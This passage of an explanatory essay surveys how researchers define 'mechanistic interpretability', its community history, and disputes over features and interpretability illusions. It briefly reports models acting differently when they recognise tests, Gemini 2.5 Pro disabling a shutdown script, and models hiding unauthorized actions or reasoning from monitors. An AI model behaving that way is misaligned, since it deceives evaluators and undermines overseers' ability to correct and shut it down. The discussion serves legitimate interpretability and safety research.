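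### What philosophers call a mechanism

Philosophers of science studied mechanistic explanation long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Their examples came from neurobiology and molecular biology. Williams and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks. They add that a mechanistic explanation helps people intervene on a phenomenon by identifying the parts that produce it.

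For an induction head, the phenomenon is that the model continues a repeated sequence. The entities are the two heads and the vectors they read, and the activities are attending and copying. Their organisation also matters, because the previous-token head has to write its information into the residual stream before the induction head reads it. The same two heads in the opposite order would not continue the sequence.

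The concept of a mechanism has no sharp boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers who work on mechanisms have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions, and instead try to capture how scientists use the term. The concept therefore doesn't determine how many steps a mechanistic explanation may leave out.

Kästner and Crook use "mechanistic" to describe a way of doing research. They recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a function into simpler ones (decomposition), assign these to parts of the system (localisation) and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) proposes the same three steps.

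Kästner and Crook's main example is the curve circuit in InceptionV1, which spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Olah's team built a hand-set version of the circuit, grouped neurons by what they responded to, traced their connections back to the input, and varied the colours and fills of artificial curves to check that the neurons weren't detecting particular curved objects.

Any of these techniques could mislead if used alone. Kästner and Crook therefore argue that the coordinated use of methods, not the methods themselves, distinguishes mechanistic interpretability. On this view, a saliency map could contribute to a mechanistic explanation but would not be one by itself.

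### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a more precise definition, which requires an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

**Model-level** explanations concern the neural network itself, which in a language model turns text into probabilities for the next token. A chatbot also contains code that chooses a token from those probabilities, and may include search tools or several models. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading its written chain of thought is a system-level explanation, not a model-level one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the restriction to model-level explanations a product of the field's history. They also acknowledge its drawback, since people interact with whole systems and a model-level explanation may not account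 for how those systems behave.

**Ontic** explanations refer to things that really exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a counterexample in an appendix, which explains a pen's fall by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off a desk. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but the aether does not exist. In interpretability, an explanation based on latents would not be ontic if the latents were only a convenient summary of the activations.

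**Causal-mechanistic** explanations go step by step from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because the heat makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. Citing the law that all metals expand when heated would not be a causal-mechanistic explanation, and neither would citing a correlation or a purpose. "This head is there to copy names" states a purpose, and a mechanistic explanation would have to describe how the head finds a name and what it writes to the residual stream.

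An explanation is **falsifiable** if a test could contradict its predictions. For example, one can test the claim that a head copies names by checking whether its output raises the logits of the names it attends to. Almost no experiment could contradict the vaguer claim that the head "has something to do with language".

The definition excludes concept-based interpretability, which looks for high-level concepts in a model's representations, and the propositional interpretability that Chalmers proposed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider either less valuable for that reason.

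The ontic condition is the hardest to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real, so they adapt an argument philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If electrons didn't exist, it would be a miracle that theories about them predict so much so well. Similarly, they argue, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's criteria for representation, the explanation is probably close to what the network does.

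An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations. This standard is stricter than the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness, which compares only outputs. The three-edge path that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 would probably fail the stricter test, because the attention head in that path seems to work differently in the intact model.

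The argument is weaker when several explanations succeed. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), describes two teams that studied the same model and produced explanations that both appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms, so at least one must have been wrong about what the network does. The paper treats the four conditions as a minimum and suggests comparing the explanations that meet them by other standards, such as simplicity and success on new data.

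An explanation can meet the conditions without being illuminating. For any input, researchers can list every multiplication and addition that leads to the output. This list is about the model, refers to real quantities, has no gaps and is easy to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such an explanation always exists but usually isn't a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

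### Translation into an algorithm

The definition Kowalska and Kwaśnicka proposed in November 2025 would exclude that list of calculations. They define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". This is close to the 2021 reverse-engineering definition, with understandable algorithms in place of source code.

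Their definition doesn't mention causes. Their survey covers methods that only observe a network as well as methods that intervene on it, and they note that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic. They also say that most current research achieves only parts of the overall goal, such as locating a feature or separating the features that share a neuron. If "translating" requires a finished algorithm, few of these studies meet the definition. If it includes any work towards one, the definition is nearly as broad as Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense.

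Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also classify mechanistic interpretability as "post-hoc", while Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with post-hoc methods. They disagree mostly about what the term means. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka mean that researchers explain a model after training it, instead of building one that is easy to interpret. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term for explanations that correlate with a model's behaviour but may not match its internal structure.

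### Six cases

One can compare the definitions by applying them to the same six studies:

- **Induction head:** researchers describe how two heads continue a repeated sequence, and confirm it with ablations.
- **Linear probe:** a classifier predicts from a layer's activations whether a noun is plural.
- **Saliency map:** gradients show which pixels most affected an image classifier's output.
- **Sparse autoencoder (SAE) with no interventions:** researchers label latents by looking at the text that activates them.
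- **Steering vector:** adding a direction to the residual stream makes a model refuse harmless requests.
- **Behavioural test:** researchers check whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give some of the verdicts below, and the rest come from applying each definition to the study as described. The definitions from 2021 and November 2025 share a column because both require an algorithm.

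| Study | Complete causal path | Causal mechanism at intermediate layers | Any study of internals | Philosophers' mechanism | Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as a gap | Yes |
| Linear probe | No | No | Yes | No | No | Only as a step |
| Saliency map | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| SAE, no interventions | No | No | Yes | No, only possible parts | No | Only as a step |
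| Steering vector | No | Arguably | Yes | No, only one part | No | Only as a step |
| Behavioural test | No | No | No | No, only the phenomenon | No | No |

All the definitions exclude saliency maps, so they preserve the contrast Olah wanted, but they don't exclude gradients. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers in mechanistic interpretability have returned to gradient-based attribution. Marks and colleagues, for example, used gradients to estimate how much each latent affects a model's output. Unlike a gradient for a pixel, a gradient for a latent gives information about the inside of the network.

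### Where the definitions disagree

Induction heads are a standard example of mechanistic interpretability, yet they fail the strictest definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation have no gaps sounds just as strict, but their companion paper rates circuits as fully causal-mechanistic. One way to reconcile these is to specify what is being explained. The two heads in the circuit may fully explain why the induction head attends to a particular token, but they only partly explain why a large model predicted "B". The same explanation comes much closer to being complete in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, because researchers can follow the path through the two heads from the tokens to the logits.

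**Probes and sparse autoencoders** count as mechanistic only in the broad sense, or as steps towards an algorithm. This can change if researchers add an intervention. Suppose they remove the probe's direction from the activations and the model starts to choose "is" where it should choose "are". This is evidence that the model uses the direction to make verbs agree with nouns, and it brings the study much closer to the narrow sense. Whether work with a probe is mechanistic therefore depends on the whole study, not just the tool. The companion paper's table gives sparse autoencoders an intermediate rating for causal-mechanistic explanation, which makes sense because researchers use them both with and without interventions.

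**Steering vectors** are the most disputed case, because they provide causal evidence but little explanation. A direction that makes a model refuse might activate the components that normally recognise harmful requests, or it might bypass them and directly raise the logits of words such as "Sorry". The steering experiment doesn't distinguish between these mechanisms. It may still meet the narrow definition, which only requires a function from causes to effects that explains part of the process.

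Researchers differ on whether representation engineering, which finds and manipulates high-level concepts inside a model, is mechanistic. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, divide interpretability into behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic approaches. They call representation engineering concept-based because it starts from concepts and works down, and they reserve "mechanistic" for work that starts from components and builds up to a precise account of the computation. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, although the researchers who proposed it presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. For Kästner and Crook, it is enough that researchers look for patterns inside the model as part of a coordinated effort to explain how it functions.

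**Behavioural tests** do not count as mechanistic under any of the definitions, but Williams and colleagues warn against drawing too sharp a contrast between behaviour and mechanism. Behavioural tests identify the phenomena that mechanisms have to explain, and patterns of error can help to distinguish between possible algorithms. For example, Wang and colleagues tested their prediction about a second mention of Mary by changing only the prompt and measuring only the output, but the result was relevant to a claim about what happens inside the model.

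## "Mechanistic" as the name of a community

The technical definitions of "mechanistic" don't explain why researchers have applied the word to some papers but not to others that use the same methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in such cases, the word describes a paper's authors. They cite a 2024 tweet in which Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, said that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

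### Two cultural senses

Saphra and Wiegreffe define two cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" alongside the technical ones. In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew out of Olah's circuits work and the AI safety movement. In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Four imaginary studies show how the senses differ:

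| Study | Narrow technical: causal mechanisms | Broad technical: any internals | Narrow cultural: the community's work | Broad cultural: all interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational linguists probe a model for plural nouns | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Computational linguists use ablations to explain how a model makes verbs agree with nouns | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Researchers from an AI safety forum probe a model for plural nouns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
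| The same forum researchers study a model by changing its prompts | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The linguists' ablations fit the technical meaning of "mechanistic" better than the forum researchers' probe does, so if people call only the probe mechanistic, they are going by who did the work.

### How two communities formed

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of the insides of neural language models, most of which were then recurrent networks. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020, ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. These researchers trained probes, studied attention patterns and looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and some confirmed their findings with interventions.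 They occasionally called the algorithms inside a network "mechanisms".

Machine-learning researchers outside NLP paid more attention to images than to language. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, so people in that field could learn something useful about Olah's work from his new term. NLP researchers would have learned much less from it, because they had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods and mostly looked inside their models already.

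In 2021, after several of its members had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the circuits group switched from vision models to language models. Its work on induction heads was new to NLP researchers, who had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour but not how pairs of heads work together. But Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the group's goals and methods as a direct continuation of existing NLP research, although they had been a real departure in vision research.

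The newcomers who followed the group into language models often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many hoped that understanding AI systems would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their results on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or discussed them on Discord, on Slack and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing interpretability research because it might help others build dangerous systems.

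Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. In summer 2024, MATS scholars spent ten weeks in Berkeley on projects that included mechanistic interpretability, evaluations and governance. Popular guides to the field often began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss the earlier work. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed.

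The two groups came into closer contact when the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. NLP researchers complained on social media that some of their work was not new. Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised a paper for ignoring about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. The paper was apparently the one that proposed representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. If so, his criticism shows tension between NLP and AI safety researchers but is poor evidence of how people used the word "mechanistic".

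Many NLP researchers later adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, since students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Using the label also signalled that a researcher was taking part in the newer community's discussions. In 2023, BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel, where they discussed the divide. In 2024, NLP researchers still made more use of linguistics and automata theory, and the newer community still preferred general machine-learning conferences to ACL ones.

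The groups have since mixed. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe scattered research communities as having increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". Barez's co-authors include Saphra and Hassan Sajjad, who was studying individual neurons in translation models in 2019.

### Does the label follow people or methods?

Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument depends partly on the claim that the two communities use the same methods, and there is good evidence that they do. NLP researchers were doing arithmetic with word vectors in 2013, and steering vectors rely on similar additive structure. Both communities train linear probes, and both connect behaviours to individual neurons or attention heads. The logit lens, a popular way to read a model's developing prediction from its intermediate layers, is a kind of probe.

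The communities have run into the same problems. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap and colleagues' experiments with randomised language models raised the same problem for sparse autoencoders.

But similar methods alone don't show that the label depends on who did the work. The older work may have been mechanistic in the broad technical sense without anyone thinking to call it that. Supporting the social explanation also requires cases in which people knew about a piece of work, recognised its methods as mechanistic, and still withheld the label.

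Saphra and Wiegreffe's best case comes from a guide to the field that Neel Nanda wrote in 2022. Instead of giving a strict technical definition, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and referred to its culture and "research taste". He classified activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper on ROME, a method for changing facts stored in a language model by editing its weights. Yet he classified ROME itself as non-mechanistic. (Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the use of activation patching on neural networks to two earlier papers, both from 2020.)

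Nanda's classification is partly defensible on technical grounds. "Mechanistic interpretability" could reasonably include activation patching, which helps to explain a model, and exclude ROME, which changes it. This is a good reason to exclude the editing method, but not the whole ROME paper, which used activation patching to investigate where GPT models store facts. The social explanation also fits, because Belinkov was one of the paper's authors. Another author, David Bau, was helping to run a workshop series called New England Mechanistic Interpretability by 2024, so the boundary had probably moved by then.

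One guide is limited evidence for a claim about a whole field, and Saphra and Wiegreffe don't provide a systematic count. They sort papers into the two communities mainly by how the lead authors entered the field. This makes sense for a history of the communities, but it can't show that other people use the word "mechanistic" the same way. To test that, someone could record the methods and the authors' backgrounds for a large sample of papers, then check which better predicts whether people call a paper mechanistic. The social media posts Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are less reliable, since people annoyed by a paper are more likely to post about it.

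Saphra and Wiegreffe also take the return to gradient-based attribution as a sign that the community has abandoned its original contrast with saliency. This shows that the meaning of "mechanistic" has changed, but not that the word now names a community. Gradients for attention heads or latents fit the broad technical sense, so that sense can explain the change without reference to who the researchers are.

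There is also evidence against a purely social reading. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that most explicit definitions are still technical, and later definitions have been too. Barez and colleagues define the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference, asked for papers that improve "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". The organisers said they would take an "expansive view" of what this could include, and they didn't require any connection to a community.

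People may not use a word the way they define it, so it also helps to look at what they apply it to. Barez and colleagues say that much early research can count as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. They include Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on learned representations, Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a recurrent network's internal states, and work from the 1990s that extracted simple automata from recurrent networks. All of this research predates the community that formed around 2020, so it can count only because of what the researchers studied.

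The same survey also covers tools that match a model's output word for word with its training text, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Its scope is therefore wider than its definition, and in places close to the broad cultural sense. That sense hardly identifies a community, though, since it includes all interpretability research, whoever does it. The narrow cultural sense probably describes usage best between 2021 and 2023, when the communities were more separate. Since NLP researchers adopted the label, readers can infer much less from it about who wrote a paper.

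### "Ambitious mech interp"

By 2026, people in AI safety often used "mech interp" for any technique that uses a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. They had begun to call the original goal of reverse-engineering a network "ambitious mech interp" to distinguish it from this broader use.

This change can mislead people who read older work. Someone who wrote in 2022 that mech interp would detect deceptive models may have meant that researchers would understand the models' algorithms well enough to find the deception. A linear probe that detects some lies is mech interp in the newer sense, but it doesn't confirm that prediction. Some people object to calling probes mechanistic because they don't reveal a mechanism.

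People have coined a separate term for reverse engineering, and some complain that a method doesn't deserve the name "mech interp". Both facts support the technical reading, because people would have no reason to do either if the name only identified a community. The meaning has become broader, but it still depends on what researchers do with a model.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Researchers now often contrast "ambitious" with "pragmatic" interpretability, largely because of a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. The team would try simple methods before complicated ones and measure progress on "proxy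 tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal.

Their main example comes from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders worked no better for this than simple steering.

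In another example, the DeepMind team studied a model's behaviour without looking inside it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

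Nanda and colleagues say their new approach is not really mech interp. They don't think this matters, because they mainly want people with the community's "skills, tools, and tastes" to work on the most useful problems. The approach would count as mech interp in the narrow cultural sense, since a mechanistic interpretability team did the work, so their answer supports the technical reading of the term. But they also use the term socially, for people rather than papers, when they address "mech interp researchers" as a group with shared skills and tastes, whatever methods the group uses next.

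### The argument over pragmatism

Nanda and colleagues argue that without proxy tasks, researchers can easily fool themselves about how much progress they are making. Their team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built from a few latents would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data. The prediction was mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

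A commenter on the post objected that this way of choosing projects could prevent the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have given up if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and say their own team disagrees about how much to do. But they expect interpretability already has too much of it, because many researchers find it more appealing than applied work.

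*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that studying a model's internals takes extra work, and that researchers who do it must compete with methods that avoid that work. Research will then survive only if it beats the simpler methods, even if other research would have produced more understanding. The essay argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

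The two goals aren't always separate. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. To succeed, they had to learn something about the model. The objection applies better to tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where a classifier can score highly without anyone understanding why it works.

Nanda now considers the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds over the previous five years.

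Others have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Zoom In* co-author Cammarata argues that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret. After he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (presumably a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job.

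Cammarata also retracts the example of superposition in *Zoom In*, in which information about cars was supposedly spread over dog neurons. Later neurons don't read that combination, so he now thinks the network wasn't storing information about cars there. His percentages depend on what counts as one job, and knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of knowing the algorithm. Still, if the results hold up, researchers may have abandoned the ambitious goal too early.

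Cammarata's essay shows that researchers still use "mechanistic interpretability" for ambitious work. But it doesn't help decide between the social and technical readings of the term. Cammarata belongs to the original circuits group and also studies neurons and circuits, so we would expect him to use the term under either reading.

### Workshops and priorities in 2026

In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the field's workshop at ICML 2026 partly around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The previous workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people. Their abstract defines mechanistic interpretability as "the study of how neural networks function". This definition is technical, but so broad that it excludes little interpretability research. The call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed methods, tools,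 applications, evaluations and theory.

The posters at that workshop included work with linear probes, which don't count as mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. Posters were similarly varied at the August 2025 meeting of the New England workshop that Bau had helped to start. They covered attention heads that act as filters, planning in language models, the geometry of word embeddings, and how image generators arrange objects (NEMI, 2025). Describing the geometry of embeddings doesn't by itself identify a causal mechanism, but it involves a model's internals. Most of these topics therefore fit the broad technical sense, and a researcher could present any of them without belonging to a particular community.

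Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from the ambitious goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. The team now gives more attention to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

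One reason is that AI models may be getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes behaved badly, including by attacking real computer systems or trying to hide unauthorized actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

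The change at Anthropic is mainly about priorities, so it is only weak evidence about what "mechanistic" means. Lindsey connects "mechanisms" with the older goal, which fits the narrow technical sense. Monitors that read activations would still count as mechanistic in the broad technical sense, even if nobody explained how the model produced those activations. They would also count in the narrow cultural sense, because of who builds them. Research that these teams do without looking inside a model is a better test of how the word is used, and in the Gemini case the researchers themselves declined to call it mechanistic.

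In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that the AI safety community might turn against mechanistic interpretability, and that many researchers and some of the funding might then leave the field. Two of the field's best-known teams have since given up complete reverse engineering as their main goal, but both still study the insides of models.

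## What the ambiguity costs and how researchers propose to repair it

Researchers often complain that loose use of "feature", "circuit" and "mechanistic" does harm, but they have documented only some of that harm. The clearest case is a comparison of circuit-finding methods that Miller and colleagues re-examined. The comparison penalised the methods for leaving out an edge that matters only under a different kind of ablation from the one the methods used.

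It is harder to show that loose wording has misled readers, made researchers argue at cross purposes or caused them to repeat old work.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) identifies four kinds of object that are called "features": neurons, directions, units of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes of a circuit. Researchers can intervene on all of them, but they have little else in common. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, looks for the underlying factors that generated a dataset, such as the position and colour of objects in a set of photographs. "We recovered the features" could therefore be a claim about a dictionary or about the factors that generated the data. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for any subspace, whether or not it means anything.

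Their main worry is that researchers use evidence of one kind to support a claim of another. They distinguish three kinds of question, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Association:** do certain activations tend to occur when a model refuses a request?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, which the model answered, would a given change have made it refuse?

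Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the next. For example, suppose a layer has two relevant coordinates. The first, a, is 1 if the prompt mentions a weapon. The second, b, is 1 if the model has classified the request as harmful. Later layers don't use a, and they produce a refusal whenever b is 1. In the researchers' dataset, every harmful prompt mentions a weapon and no harmless prompt does.

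1. The researchers train a probe to predict refusal. Because a and b always match, a probe that reads a, b or their average is 100 per cent accurate.
2. Suppose training produces the probe that reads a. The researchers can correctly report that refusal is decodable from this layer.
3. They write that the layer "encodes a refusal feature". Some readers take this to mean that changing a would change whether the model refuses.
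4. Someone sets a to 0 on a harmful prompt, and the model still refuses. Setting b to 0 would have made it comply.

The researchers' measurements were correct, but whether a counts as a feature depends on the definition. It can count if a feature only has to predict something, but not if a feature must also affect behaviour, as Barez and colleagues require. Adding an intervention reduces this problem but may not remove it. If the probe had read the average of a and b, removing its direction would have set both to 0 and made the model comply, even though the a half of that direction has no effect.

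To estimate how common such mismatches are, Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 186 claims from 50 papers by the strength of the method and the strength of the wording. They treated words such as "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, along with calling something "the circuit". The wording was stronger than the method in 53.5 per cent of claims, or 47 per cent after they discounted cases that rested only on conventional phrases. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of mismatches, at 64 per cent. Mismatches were no more common in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

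These figures show that readers could easily take many claims too strongly, but not how many readers have. The study treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". Seven language models classified how strongly the claims were worded, and their classifications agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Joshi and colleagues say the results don't show that the underlying findings are unreliable, and mention a paper with overstated wording whose findings several groups had replicated.

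### The dispute over "interpretability illusions"

A direction can also pass an intervention test for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an "interpretability illusion". They examined methods such as distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that changes the output in a desired way when patched. Such a direction can combine two parts: one that varies with the property of interest but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching uses the variation in the first part to switch on the second.

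Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden neurons. An input x produces the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0. Suppose a researcher wants the network to respond to the input 1 as it would to 5. Copying h₃ from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues consider the second result illusory because it works through h₂, which is never active on a real input.

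In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" and call such results "simply discoveries about distributed representations". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues had proposed a test that removes the part of a direction that later weights map to zero and checks whether the patch still works. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied it to h₃, the supposedly genuine direction, the output fell from 5 to 1.8.

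That result depends on the length of what remains. Patching normally uses a direction of length one, and Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling would make the drop larger. In fact it removes the drop, because only one direction in this network affects the output:

| Direction patched, from input 5 into input 1 | Output | Ignored part removed | Ignored part removed and the rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
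| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the test identifies h₃ as the genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the labels are artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction play the role of h₃.

Much of this disagreement is about what "feature" means. Both groups accept the arithmetic, and both expect such directions to be common in the MLP layers of real models. The combination of h₁ and h₂ is a feature if any direction that controls the output in the right way counts as one, but not if a feature has to be something the network uses on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues admit that calling an explanation illusory presupposes a true one, and that they can't easily define what would make an explanation true.

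The groups also disagreed about evidence from GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that records which name comes first in the indirect-object task. They found one in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant, and patching it reduced the logit gap between the names by 46.7 per cent. The reduction fell to 13.5 per cent when they removed the part that later weights ignore, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the gap. A direction in the residual stream, by contrast, reduced the gap by 140.7 per cent, or 127.5 per cent after a similar removal. (Above 100 per cent, the model on average prefers the other name.)

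Wu and colleagues obtained similar results but interpreted them as a failure to find anything, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4 per cent of the time. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent would halve the logit gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is good evidence that such an effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

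In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed which fact a model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might only supply the other answer. Researchers could check this by training a direction on many facts and testing it on new ones, even if they disagree about the word "illusion".

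Later work replaced the word with distinctions that are easier to test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) divides departures from a model's normal activations into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones, which can activate "hidden pathways" that are inactive on natural inputs. Whether a departure is pernicious depends on the claim. Activating a hidden pathway should concern someone who wants to explain the model, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control it.

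In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, so switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. In models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes of distributed alignment search on a pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways.

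In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions showed signs of relying on a hidden pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement showed such signs, but only when the search deliberately excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary use. However, the detection method is unreliable when every neuron in a hidden pathway stays within its normal range, so these figures could be too low.

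### Did the split cause duplicated research?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that researchers in the newer mechanistic interpretability community often reinvented methods and rediscovered findings from NLP. Their most direct evidence is social media complaints by Andreas, Belinkov and others, one of whom said the newcomers were rediscovering manifolds.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also list precedents, such as the work on sparse encoding that NLP researchers were publishing by 2018, five years before Bricken and colleagues' work on sparse autoencoders. A precedent doesn't show that the later researchers wasted their time, since repeating an experiment on a new kind of model can be worthwhile. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't say how many experiments researchers would have skipped if they had known the older literature.

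It is also unclear how much the word "mechanistic" contributed to the duplication of research. The two communities published in different places, which could have caused duplication whatever they called their work. Other terms may also have made earlier research harder to find. Makelov and colleagues note that activation patching is also called "interchange intervention", "resample ablation" and "causal tracing".

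### Stating what was measured

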